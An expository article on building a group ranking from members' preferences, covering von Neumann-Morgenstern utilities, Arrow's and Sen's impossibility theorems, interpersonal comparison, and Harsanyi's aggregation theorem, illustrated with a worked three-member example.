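# Building a group's evaluation from its members' utilities: Harsanyi's theorem and its alternatives

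## The problem, the basic concepts and a worked example

A group evaluation is a ranking of options, including risky ones, on behalf of a group. Economists and philosophers, mostly in social choice theory and welfare economics, study how to build such a ranking from the preferences of the group's members. A member can be a person, a company or a state, as long as it has its own preferences. The best-known result is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It gives conditions under which the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

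The problem arises whenever a single decision applies to several parties. When a family eats the same dinner, a system that recommends food to households, such as the one in *FairFRESH* (2026), has to trade one person's tastes against another's. A company's board adopts one budget, though each director might prefer a different one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, mentions trade between two states and negotiations between an employer and a union. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together. Another of the paper's examples is a couple whose household robot receives conflicting commands.

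A family or a board can argue each case as it comes, but two parties who build a machine to act for both of them are less able to do so. The machine needs something to maximise before the first conflict arises, so they have to settle the combined evaluation in advance. Critch points out that parties who cannot agree will obtain separate machines that compete with each other, which between states could mean an arms race.

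### Lotteries and the four axioms

Most real choices have uncertain outcomes, so the evaluation has to cover risky options as well. The standard model of a risky option is a lottery, a probability distribution over outcomes. Nash calls it an "anticipation" and gives the example of a Mr. Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. A sure outcome is also a lottery, one that gives that outcome probability 1.

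Everyone involved accepts the probabilities in a lottery. Economists call this "risk", as distinct from "uncertainty". Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate risk with roulette, where the game determines the probabilities, and uncertainty with a horse race, where each bettor forms their own.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book on the theory of games, set out what a person's preferences among lotteries must look like if the person is to count as maximising the expected value of some number attached to each outcome. Lists of the required axioms differ in detail. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use four:

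- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks lottery A no lower than B, and B no lower than C, also ranks A no lower than C.
- Independence: if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when the same chance of the same third lottery enters both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B.

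Independence is the most important of the four axioms, and a coin toss illustrates it. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, and a coin toss will decide whether they get water (heads) or the drink they named beforehand (tails). On heads their choice makes no difference, and on tails it is the same choice between tea and coffee, so they should still name tea. Continuity excludes outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. All four axioms also rest on the assumption that a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries is as good as the simple lottery with the probabilities multiplied out.

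### How to measure a utility

If an agent satisfies the axioms, we can derive its utilities from its choices. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with fruit. In their example, a person likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. We assign a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability p at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a lottery that yields a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. A p of 0.7 means that strawberries are fairly close to bananas in utility. If p is only 0.1, the person would give up a sure strawberry for a slim chance of a banana, so strawberries must be close to coconuts.

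The utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its prizes because utilities are defined as probabilities, so the arithmetic of probabilities applies to them. Suppose the strawberry has utility 0.7 and an apple 0.3, and a coin toss decides which one the person gets. The person is indifferent between the strawberry and a 0.7 chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise, so we can replace the strawberry with that chance. We can likewise replace the apple with a 0.3 chance of a banana. The only possible prizes are now a banana and a coconut, and the overall chance of a banana is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. By definition, this is the utility of the coin toss.

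The method also works for fruit that is better or worse than both endpoints. If the person prefers grapes to bananas, and finds a sure banana exactly as good as an 80% chance of grapes with a coconut otherwise, then grapes get 1/0.8 = 1.25. A similar calculation gives a negative number to fruit worse than a coconut.

A function that an observer obtains in this way is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, or vNM utility for short. The choice of endpoints was only a convenience. Somebody else might put coconuts at 20 and bananas at 70, and the conversion is then

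new utility = (70 − 20) × old utility + 20.

The strawberry moves to 55, the apple to 35, and the coin toss between them to 45, which is still halfway. In general, if u is a vNM utility function for an agent, so is au + b for any positive a and any b. Mongin and Pivato note that only these changes, called positive affine transformations, preserve the expected-utility formula. The number a sets the unit of the scale and b sets its zero, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the size of a degree and in where zero lies. We learn about the agent from the ratio between two utility differences, not from a or b. On both scales, the gap between strawberry and apple is 0.4 times the gap between banana and coconut.

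This freedom to choose the unit and zero is harmless for one agent, but it is a serious problem for a group because each member's scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero. A claim that one member gains more than another is an interpersonal comparison, and the measurement above gives no basis for making one.

### Ann, Ben and Cal

Three members, Ann, Ben and Cal, must choose among three plans (P, Q and R) and the status quo (S). The table gives their vNM utilities, with each member's utility for S set to 0, and three ways of combining them.

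| Option | Ann | Ben | Cal | Sum | Product | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 90 | 5 | 195 | 45,000 | 5 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 50 | 170 | 180,000 | 50 |
| R | 55 | 55 | 55 | 165 | 166,375 | 55 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column can be interpreted on its own, as one person's preferences between lotteries. Ann is indifferent between Q for certain and a 60% chance of P with S otherwise. For Cal, whose best option is R, Q is as good as a 10 in 11 chance of R with S otherwise, and P is as good as a 1 in 11 chance of R with S otherwise. These statements remain true if we change the unit of anyone's utility.

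The table also assumes that the three columns share one scale, so that Ann's 60 under Q equals Ben's 60 and exceeds Cal's 50. No lottery can test this assumption. It is provisional, but people do rely on similar assumptions in real decisions. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) gives the example of medical triage, which relies on comparing patients by measures such as life-years or chances of survival.

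### What unanimity settles

The group can rank some options by its members' agreement alone, without adding or multiplying their utilities. Two conditions, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, specify how. Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent between two options if all its members are. Strong Pareto, which Mongin and Pivato call "strict", requires the group to prefer one option to another if at least one member prefers it and no member prefers the other. Harsanyi's motive for such a principle was individualist. He thought the group's evaluation should rest on its members' own evaluations, and not on any separate interests of the state or the culture.

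Strong Pareto ranks S last, since Ann, Ben and Cal all prefer every plan to it. It does not rank the plans against one another. Ann and Ben rank them P, Q, R and Cal ranks them R, Q, P, so every move from one plan to another makes somebody worse off.

The Pareto frontier consists of the options, including lotteries, from which no switch can make one member better off without making another worse off. A lottery can be better than a plan for some members and worse for none, even when no other single plan is. A 10% chance of P with R otherwise gives expected utilities of 59.5 to Ann, 58.5 to Ben and 50 to Cal. Q gives Cal the same 50 and the other two slightly more, so Q stays on the frontier, but narrowly. If Q had been worth only 58 to Ann and to Ben, the lottery would have been better for both of them and no worse for Cal. P and R are also on the frontier, since P is Ann's unique best option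 and R is Cal's.

On a graph of the members' utilities, lotteries fill in the straight line between any two attainable points, so the attainable set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. Both Nash and Critch rely on this. Critch's machine chooses one of its possible policies by lottery at the start and then keeps to it.

The usual definition of Pareto optimality, which *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) states in full, rules out an option if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Critch's formal definition is weaker and rules out an option only if another is better for every party. A plan worth 100 to Ann, 90 to Ben and 4 to Cal would meet the weaker definition but not the usual one, because P is better for Cal and equally good for Ann and Ben.

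### Four rules, three answers

With S ruled out because everyone prefers P to it, the group still has to choose among P, Q and R. P wins a majority vote against either Q or R, because Ann and Ben outvote Cal. P also has the largest sum of utilities, 195 against 170 for Q and 165 for R. Q has the largest product, 180,000 against 166,375 for R and 45,000 for P. Nash's theory of bargaining uses the product, but applies it to the members' gains over what they would get without an agreement. A group that wants its worst-off member to do as well as possible, the criterion associated with the philosopher John Rawls, will choose R, where nobody has less than 55.

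*Optimal Voting* (2026) places the last three rules in one family with a parameter p, where p = 1 gives the sum, p = 0 gives the product, and the minimum is the limit as p goes to minus infinity. One way to write the family is to raise each utility to the power p, take the average, and then take the p-th root (at p = 0, the formula is replaced by its limit, the geometric mean). In the example, P ranks first from p = 1 down to about 0.65, Q from there down to about −6.6, and R below that. A lower p makes a low utility count more against an option, but the members' preferences don't determine which p to use.

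So a group that adopts one of these rules owes its members a reason. Majority voting is simple, but it ignores how much anyone gains or loses, so Cal's fall from 50 to 5 counts no more than a fall from 50 to 49 would. The sum does take amounts into account. Ann and Ben together get 70 more under P than under Q, while Cal gets 45 less. If the scale really is common, that is a serious argument for P, but it is also the argument Cal has most reason to resent. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes the general weakness that the sum rates a population with half its members at 1 and half at 0 as highly as one in which everybody has 0.5.

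The product and the minimum both respond to that complaint, but they make the result depend heavily on the worst-off person. As the same work observes, a single person at zero brings either measure down to zero, whatever everyone else has. Using the minimum can also mean giving up large gains for others to secure a small gain for the worst-off person. Even if Q were worth 1,000 each to Ann and Ben, a group that looked only at its worst-off member would still choose R, because it gives Cal 5 more units. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) cites Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson's older framework from welfare economics for the general point that any particular formula for combining utilities requires a value judgement.

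The provisional common scale is just as questionable. Multiplying all of Cal's numbers by 1.6 changes none of Cal's preferences, but the sums become 198 for P, 200 for Q and 198 for R, so Q wins. With a factor of 3 they are 205, 270 and 275, and R wins. Any of the three plans can have the largest sum, depending on a unit that we cannot infer from Cal's choices. *FairFRESH* gives a similar example of a household with two members and two foods. The foods are worth 0.1 and 0.3 to the first member and 0.2 and 0.5 to the second. The total is largest when the first member gets the first food (0.1 + 0.5 against 0.3 + 0.2), but if the first member's numbers are doubled, it is largest when that member gets the second food.

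Rescaling Cal's utility can also change which option the minimum favours. Multiplying it by 1.6 is enough to make the minimum favour Q, because Cal then has 80 under Q and the worst-off members are Ann and Ben, at 60. The product's ranking stays the same, because a new unit for Cal multiplies every option's product by the same factor. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) finds the same contrast in a game, where rescaling one player's utility changes a measure of efficiency based on the sum but not one based on the product.

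But the product depends on the zero. Add 100 to each of Cal's numbers, which again changes no preferences, and the products become 945,000 for P, 540,000 for Q and 468,875 for R, so P now wins. The ranking by sum stays the same, since every option's total rises by 100. Of the four rules, only the majority vote depends on neither the unit nor the zero, because it uses only the members' rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) states the general lesson that the group's ranking depends both on the axioms one imposes and on the information available for comparing one member's welfare with another's.

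## Deciding what to ask of members: rankings, utilities or comparable utilities

A group has to decide what to ask its members before it can combine their preferences. The simplest request is a ranking of the options from best to worst. A vNM utility function takes more work, since members have to choose between lotteries. Comparable utilities also require a judgement about how one member's utility compares with another's, which can't be inferred from anyone's choices. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that rankings are not enough, at least under conditions that look reasonable at first sight.

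### Majority cycles

Majority voting works smoothly with the original rankings (P, Q, R for Ann and Ben, and R, Q, P for Cal). Other preferences cause trouble. Suppose the three rankings were:

- Ann: P, Q, R
- Ben: Q, R, P
- Cal: R, P, Q

Ann and Cal now prefer P to Q, Ann and Ben prefer Q to R, and Ben and Cal prefer R to P. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever plan the group adopts, there is another plan that two of the three members prefer. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

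A cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the group votes on P and Q first, P wins and then loses to R. If it starts with Q and R, Q wins and then loses to P. If it starts with P and R, R wins and then loses to Q.

The original rankings avoid a cycle because nobody puts Q last. We can place the plans on a line, with Q between P and R, so that each member likes a plan less the further it lies from that member's favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives tax rates as a plausible case. But a group that wants a rule before it knows its members' preferences cannot assume they will be single-peaked.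 If all combinations of rankings are equally likely, cycles become more common with more members and options, though even small departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

### Arrow's conditions

Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. A rule, in his sense, takes a profile of rankings, one for each member, and returns a ranking for the group. In their modern form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states them, his conditions are:

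- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
- Ordering: the group's ranking is complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each member ranks x and y. If two profiles agree on that pair, member by member, the group ranks the pair the same way in both.
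- Non-dictatorship: no member is such that, in every profile and for every pair, the group prefers x to y whenever that member does.

Arrow's theorem states that with three or more options and a finite number of members, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is unrelated to the independence axiom for lotteries, despite the name.

Majority voting satisfies every condition except ordering. The Borda count satisfies every condition except independence of irrelevant alternatives. With four options, it gives an option 4 points for each first place, 3 for each second, 2 for each third and 1 for each last. In the original example, with the status quo S last on every list, P gets 10 points, Q 9, R 8 and S 3. Suppose Cal's list changes to Q, R, S, P. Cal still prefers Q to P, and Ann's and Ben's lists are unchanged, but Q now has 10 points and P has 9, so the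 group has reversed its ranking of P and Q although no member has.

### The proof

Starr and Moon (2010), in *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem*, take the proof from the economist Amartya Sen. It uses the idea of a decisive coalition. A coalition is decisive over x against y if the group prefers x to y whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever the others prefer. Weak Pareto makes the whole membership decisive over every pair. A dictator is a single member who is decisive over every pair. The proof starts with the whole membership and removes members until one is left.

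The proof first shows that a coalition that prevails over everyone else on one pair is decisive over every pair. Suppose the group prefers P to Q when the coalition's members do and everyone else prefers Q. Consider a profile in which the coalition's members rank P above Q and Q above R, while everyone else puts Q above both P and R and ranks P and R in any way. The group prefers P to Q by assumption, and Q to R because every member does, so by transitivity it prefers P to R. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, this last preference depends only on how members rank P and R. The coalition's members all prefer P to R, and we assumed nothing about how the others rank that pair, so the coalition is decisive over P against R.

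A similar profile shows that the coalition has power over R against Q. The coalition's members rank R above P and P above Q, and everyone else ranks both R and Q above P. The group prefers R to P by weak Pareto and P to Q by assumption, so it prefers R to Q. We can therefore replace either option in a pair with a third option. From P against Q we get P against R, then Q against R, then Q against P, and we can reach every pair in both directions this way.

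The next part of the proof shows that a decisive coalition of two or more members always contains a smaller one. Suppose Ann and Ben together are decisive, and take the profile that produced the majority cycle. Ann and Ben both prefer Q to R, so the group does too. Its ranking of P and R is still open, and there are two possibilities:

- The group prefers P to R. Only Ann has that preference, so the group has sided with Ann against everyone else. By independence of irrelevant alternatives it must do so whenever she stands alone on this pair, and her power then spreads to every pair. Ann is a dictator.
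- The group does not prefer P to R. It then ranks Q above R, and R at least as high as P, so it prefers Q to P. Only Ben has that preference, and by the same reasoning Ben is a dictator.

The argument works for a coalition of any size if we give one part of it Ann's ranking, the other part Ben's, and everyone outside it Cal's. In a group of three, we start with all three members and separate Cal from Ann and Ben, which shows that either Cal is a dictator or Ann and Ben are jointly decisive. If the group is finite, repeated splitting must end with one person. Most published proofs have these two steps, as Cato notes, although shorter ones exist.

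### The case against independence of irrelevant alternatives

The proof uses independence of irrelevant alternatives throughout, and critics of the theorem have mostly attacked that condition. Arrow defended it with the case of a candidate who dies after an election, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But in that case the preferences stay the same and an option disappears, whereas the condition compares different preferences over the same options. Arrow later added that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied with the 2000 American presidential election. The condition excludes voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from the comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot and opinions about him were as easy to observe as any others. A more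 practical defence is that rules that violate the condition tend to reward dishonest voting, which a later section discusses.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, blames the condition on the influence of logical positivism, a philosophy that distrusted anything unobservable. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, retell his example of five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers y to x because under x the child dies of an illness that y would cure. The rankings of x and y alone seem to favour x, and they would be the same if the fifth child merely lost a toy. To register the difference, Peitler and Schlag add options in which one of the other children dies. Compared with those, an extra toy is worth almost nothing to any of the four. This is a strong objection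 to judging each pair in isolation, and it also suggests that the group should ask for utilities.

### Utilities without comparisons

Sen showed in 1970 that asking for utilities does not avoid dictatorship if the group keeps the independence condition and refuses to compare one member's utility with another's. In his framework, a rule takes a profile of utility functions instead of rankings. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group to rank x and y the same way in any two profiles where each member's utilities for x and y are unchanged. To rule out comparisons, Sen required that the group's ranking stay the same if we change the unit and zero of each member's utility function, choosing them separately for each member. With at least three options, unrestricted domain, ordering and weak Pareto, these requirements again leave only dictatorship.

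Cal's utilities for P and Q, 5 and 50, show why. By changing the unit and zero, we can turn them into 0 and 1, or into 0 and 1,000,000, and the group's ranking of P and Q must stay the same. The size of the gap therefore cannot matter. Whatever the unit and zero, the gap is 9/11 of the distance between S and R, but under independence of irrelevant alternatives the group cannot use S and R when it compares P with Q. It can use only the direction of each member's preference, which is the same information that rankings give, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

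Paul Samuelson conjectured that the impossibility would also hold if both the members and the group expressed their preferences by vNM utility functions. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for continuous rules, roughly those where small changes in the members' utilities lead to only small changes in the group's. They also showed that the conjecture is false without continuity.

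Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, gives a version of the dictatorship result that does not need continuity. The group ranks lotteries over at least three outcomes, and its members may have any von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. The ranking must satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and strong Pareto for every pair of lotteries, not just for sure outcomes. If it must also stay the same when the unit and zero of each member's utility are changed separately, some member is a dictator, even if the group's preferences violate the vNM axioms.

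A group that wants to avoid dictatorship must therefore either drop independence of irrelevant alternatives or use some form of interpersonal comparison. If it drops the condition, it can, for example, scale each member's utility using that member's best and worst options, as Peitler and Schlag do.

### Which comparisons permit which rules

A group can accept one kind of interpersonal comparison without accepting the others. It might know who is worse off without knowing who gains more from a change. For each kind, Sen listed the ways of altering members' utility numbers that preserve all meaningful information. A rule that uses only that information must give the same ranking before and after such an alteration. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in 1977, and Kevin Roberts in 1980, worked out which rules meet this requirement.

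| What the group can compare | Changes that must not affect its ranking | Main non-dictatorial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (members give rankings) | Any order-preserving change, separately for each member | None |
| Nothing (members give utilities) | A new unit and a new zero, separately for each member | None |
| Levels | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Leximin |
| Units | The same new unit for everyone, a separate new zero for each member | Sum |
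| Levels and units | The same new unit and the same new zero for everyone | Sum or leximin |
| Ratios from a fixed zero | A new unit for each member, with no change of zero | Product |

Leximin refines the rule that maximises the smallest utility. It compares options by their worst-off member, then by the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. The refinement matters because the minimum alone violates strong Pareto. An option that gives the members 100, 100 and 55 has the same minimum as R, although it is better than R for two members and worse for none.

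Comparing members' utility levels matters most in questions of distribution. Suppose the group can take money from Peter and give it to Paul. If it knows only that Peter opposes the transfer and Paul favours it, it cannot tell whether it would be taking from the rich to give to the poor or the reverse, unless it also knows who is worse off. But comparable levels do not by themselves favour the poor, since a rule that gives priority to the best-off member uses the same information. The case for leximin over that rule has to come from a view about fairness.

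Grades are another way to compare levels. If each member grades each option "good", "acceptable" or "poor", the group can rank the options by their median grades. The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki pointed out in 2007 that Arrow's theorem does not apply to such rules. But members must understand the grades in the same way. If Ann's "good" might be Cal's "acceptable", an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

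The argument for the sum, given here for two members, Ann and Ben, uses unrestricted domain, ordering, independence of irrelevant alternatives and strong Pareto. Together, these conditions imply that the group's ranking of the options may depend only on the members' utilities. The argument also uses anonymity, which means that exchanging the members' utility functions does not change the group's ranking.

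Suppose x is worth 10 more than y to Ann and 10 less to Ben. Since each member's zero is arbitrary, we can write x as (10, −10) and y as (0, 0). If the group prefers x, it must still do so after we subtract 10 from all of Ann's numbers and add 10 to all of Ben's. Now x is (0, 0) and y is (−10, 10), so (0, 0) is better than (−10, 10). By anonymity, (−10, 10) is exactly as good as (10, −10). So (0, 0) is also better than (10, −10), which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the group prefers y leads to a similar contradiction, so it must be indifferent. Options with equal sums tie, and by strong Pareto a larger sum is better.

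This proof relies on comparable units when we exchange Ann's 10 for Ben's. If we could also change Ben's unit on its own, (10, −20) and (10, −10) would both tie with (0, 0). Strong Pareto doesn't allow this, because (10, −10) is better for Ben and no worse for Ann. Mongin shows that, even without anonymity, the other conditions require the group to prefer an option with a larger weighted sum, for some set of weights that are not all zero. Those conditions could still give one member all the weight, which anonymity rules out by making the weights equal.

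The product can be justified in a similar way when all utilities are positive and zero represents something real, such as the outcome if the members reach no agreement. Multiplication replaces addition, so an option that doubles Ann's utility and halves Ben's, with the others' unchanged, ties with the original. In the example, moving from P to Q cuts Ann's utility to 60% of its original value and Ben's to two thirds, and raises Cal's tenfold. Since 0.6 × 2/3 × 10 = 4, the product is four times as large under Q.

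We now apply some of the changes in the table to Ann, Ben and Cal. If we multiply Cal's utilities by 1.8, Cal has 9 under P, 90 under Q and 99 under R. The sums for P, Q and R become 199, 210 and 209, the minimums 9, 60 and 55, and the products 81,000, 324,000 and 299,475, so Q comes first on all three measures. The next table adds three other changes.

| Change to the utilities | Largest sum | Largest minimum | Largest product |
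|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | R | Q |
| Cal's multiplied by 1.8 | Q | Q | Q |
| 100 added to Cal's | P | P | P |
| 100 added to everyone's | P | R | P |
| Square root of everyone's | Q | R | Q |

The minimum gives the same answer if we apply the same increasing function to everyone's utilities, even the square root. The sum gives a different answer after we take square roots, but a group that works with vNM utilities has no reason to do this, because the square roots misrepresent the members' preferences between lotteries. For instance, Ann is indifferent between Q and a 60% chance of P, but the square roots of her utilities would imply that she isn't.

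All these results show what a group may do with utility comparisons once it has them. Critics have long objected that they do not explain where the comparisons come from. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) respond by defining a common unit as a change to the options that raises everyone's utility by the same amount. They prove that the argument for summing utilities still works for profiles that have such a unit.

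### Which preferences count

So far the group has accepted whatever preferences its members have, including preferences about one another's lives. Sen found in 1970 that this conflicts with even a modest idea of personal rights. His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Suppose Ann, who disapproves of the book, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would most like Ann to read it, for her education, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

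If Ann and Ben may each decide what they themselves read, the group must rank "nobody reads it" above "Ann reads it", as Ann does, and "Ben reads it" above "nobody reads it", as Ben does. But both prefer "Ann reads it" to "Ben reads it", so weak Pareto requires the group to rank those two in that order, which completes a cycle. Sen's theorem states that no rule with an unrestricted domain can satisfy weak Pareto, avoid such cycles, and let at least two members each decide the group's ranking of a pair of options. The proof does not use independence of irrelevant alternatives, so dropping that condition does not help.

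*The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), an early reply, argued that information about the strength of preferences would resolve the paradoxes of social choice if it could be compared between people. Adding up comparable utilities does remove the cycle, but it can override a person's right. Suppose Ann's utilities are 10 if nobody reads the book, 5 if she does and 0 if Ben does, and Ben's are 10 if Ann reads it, 5 if he does and 0 if nobody does. The sum is then largest, at 15, if Ann reads it, even though she would rather not and has the right to decide. Since the sum always satisfies weak Pareto, it cannot guarantee such rights.

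The group could instead refuse to count some preferences. In his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi excluded antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that goodwill towards one person never obliges us to help that person hurt another. The exclusion can change a decision. If 30 of Ben's 90 units under P were pleasure at Cal's misfortune, leaving them out would reduce the sum for P from 195 to 165, and Q would win with 170. But the group can infer only the total of 90 from Ben's choices between lotteries. It would have to know his motives to identify the 30.

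Kind preferences can also distort a sum. Suppose the table of utilities records only what each member personally gets from a plan, and Cal's figures are multiplied by 1.8, so that Q leads P by 210 to 199. Now suppose Ann and Ben are friends, and each adds half of the other's personal utility to their own. Their combined total rises by half, from 190 to 285 under P and from 120 to 180 under Q. With Cal's 9 and 90, the sums are 294 for P and 270 for Q. P wins because the group counts Ann's and Ben's interests one and a half times and Cal's only once. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people get "external" and objected to this kind of double counting.

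Leaving out all external preferences would solve the problem and also settle the case of the book. If only their own reading counts, Ann does not read it and Ben does. But the group may then have to act against its members' unanimous wishes. Suppose the only free seat on a bus is worth 5 to a father and 4 to his daughter, and he cares twice as much about her gain as she does. He would lose 5 and gain 8 by letting her sit, so both want her to have the seat, but a sum of personal utilities gives it to him. Malice can create the same conflict. Suppose a plan would make each of three members lose 5 units of comfort but get 4 units of pleasure from the discomfort of each of the other two. Each would be 3 units better off overall, so all three prefer the plan, but a sum of personal utilities rejects it.

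The group therefore has to choose whether the Pareto conditions apply to its members' actual preferences or to an edited version of them. The mathematics works either way. Caradonna and Raines, for example, allow members to care about what others receive. Harsanyi's exclusion is easiest to defend for malice, because few people would regret overruling a unanimous malicious wish. It is much harder to defend for a parent's love, where the group may do better to keep the preference and adjust the weights.

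### One profile or many

Arrow's theorem does not rule out Harsanyi's group evaluation, even though both theorems use a Pareto condition. Arrow's theorem also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a condition on pairs of profiles. Under it, the group's ranking of P and Q must stay the same when members change their minds only about R. Harsanyi's theorem takes one profile of utility functions as given and describes the group's evaluation for that profile only, so the independence condition does not apply.

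Economists argued over this distinction soon after Arrow's book appeared. Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, we may expect a new ranking, but we have no reason to demand that it relate to the old one in any particular way. Samuelson took a similar view. Sen later pointed out that a rule can cover every possible profile and still escape Arrow's theorem, as long as no condition links its results for different profiles.

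In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality, which requires the group to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the members' preferences follow the same pattern on both. In the example, Ann and Ben prefer P to Q and Q to R, and Cal disagrees both times. Under neutrality, the group must therefore prefer both P to Q and Q to R, or neither. With Cal's utilities multiplied by 1.8, Ann and Ben together lose 70 units in a move from P to Q and Cal gains 81, while in a move from Q to R they lose 10 and Cal gains 9. A group that adds utilities accepts the first move and rejects the second. Neutrality rules this out because it ignores the amounts, and a group that has comparable units has no reason to accept neutrality.

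Working with one profile also has drawbacks. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, point out that nothing in Harsanyi's theorem keeps the weights the same when the members' utilities change. Nor can we use anonymity to require equal weights, because anonymity compares a profile with another in which members have exchanged utility functions. This may not matter to Ann, Ben and Cal, who know their preferences and have one decision to make, but a group that writes a constitution for future members needs a rule for many profiles.

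Mongin proved in 1994 that such a rule exists. If members may have any von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utilities over lotteries on at least three outcomes, and the group always satisfies Pareto indifference, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the vNM axioms, then a single set of weights applies to every profile. This result is consistent with the impossibility results because the rule can respond when one member's unit changes. Mongin also found that, when the group's ranking depends only on its members' utilities, requiring that ranking to obey the independence axiom for lotteries is equivalent to assuming comparable units. A group that accepts these conditions therefore implicitly commits itself to comparing its members' gains and losses.

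## Adding utilities: Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that if a group and each of its members satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. These premises include no comparison between members. Whether the sum measures anyone's welfare is a separate dispute.

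### What each premise delivers

Suppose n members have vNM utilities u₁, …, uₙ over lotteries, and the group has a vNM utility u₀. If the group satisfies Pareto indifference, there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery x,

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

The constant b does not affect the ranking. The weights can have any sign, because Pareto indifference applies only when nobody minds either way. A group that always wants the opposite of what its only member wants satisfies the condition, with a weight of −1. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, collects the stronger versions, which the economist John Weymark had set out separately:

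- If the group finds x at least as good as y whenever every member does, it has a set of weights with no negative number in it.
- If the group satisfies both Pareto indifference and strong Pareto, it has a set of weights that are all positive.
- If, for each member, there are two lotteries that matter to that member and to nobody else, the weights are unique apart from a common factor.

Strong Pareto is not always enough without Pareto indifference. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin 1995) gives the example of two members with exactly opposed preferences. Any lottery that is better for one is worse for the other, so strong Pareto never applies, and the group could rank lotteries by something that neither member cares about. This problem doesn't arise if all members prefer the same lottery in at least one pair. Ann, Ben and Cal all prefer P to S, so strong Pareto alone is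 enough to give them positive weights.

Harsanyi had already suggested a strong Pareto condition in a 1955 footnote. Coulhon and Mongin denied in 1989 that it guarantees positive weights when one member's utility can be built from the others', but De Meyer and Mongin's proof covers that case too. Other sets of weights may also describe the group. For example, if two members are exactly opposed and the group sides with the first, the weights (1, 0), (0, −1) and (2, 1) all describe it.

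### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem with two people, here called Ann and Ben, who each receive a piece of fruit. Each cares only about their own fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. An apple has utility 0.4 for Ann, and a strawberry has utility 0.7 for Ben. On the group's scale, two bananas have utility 1 and two coconuts 0. We want to find x, the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry.

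The proof compares two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann an apple, Ben a strawberry | Both a coconut |
| Second toss | Ann an apple, Ben a coconut | Ann a coconut, Ben a strawberry |

In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. In the first toss either both are lucky or neither is, while in the second exactly one is. Ann and Ben are each indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be too. The first toss is worth half of x, since two coconuts are worth nothing. The second is worth half the group's utility for "apple, coconut" plus half its utility for "coconut, strawberry". Since the tosses are worth the same, x is the sum of the group's utilities for those two outcomes.

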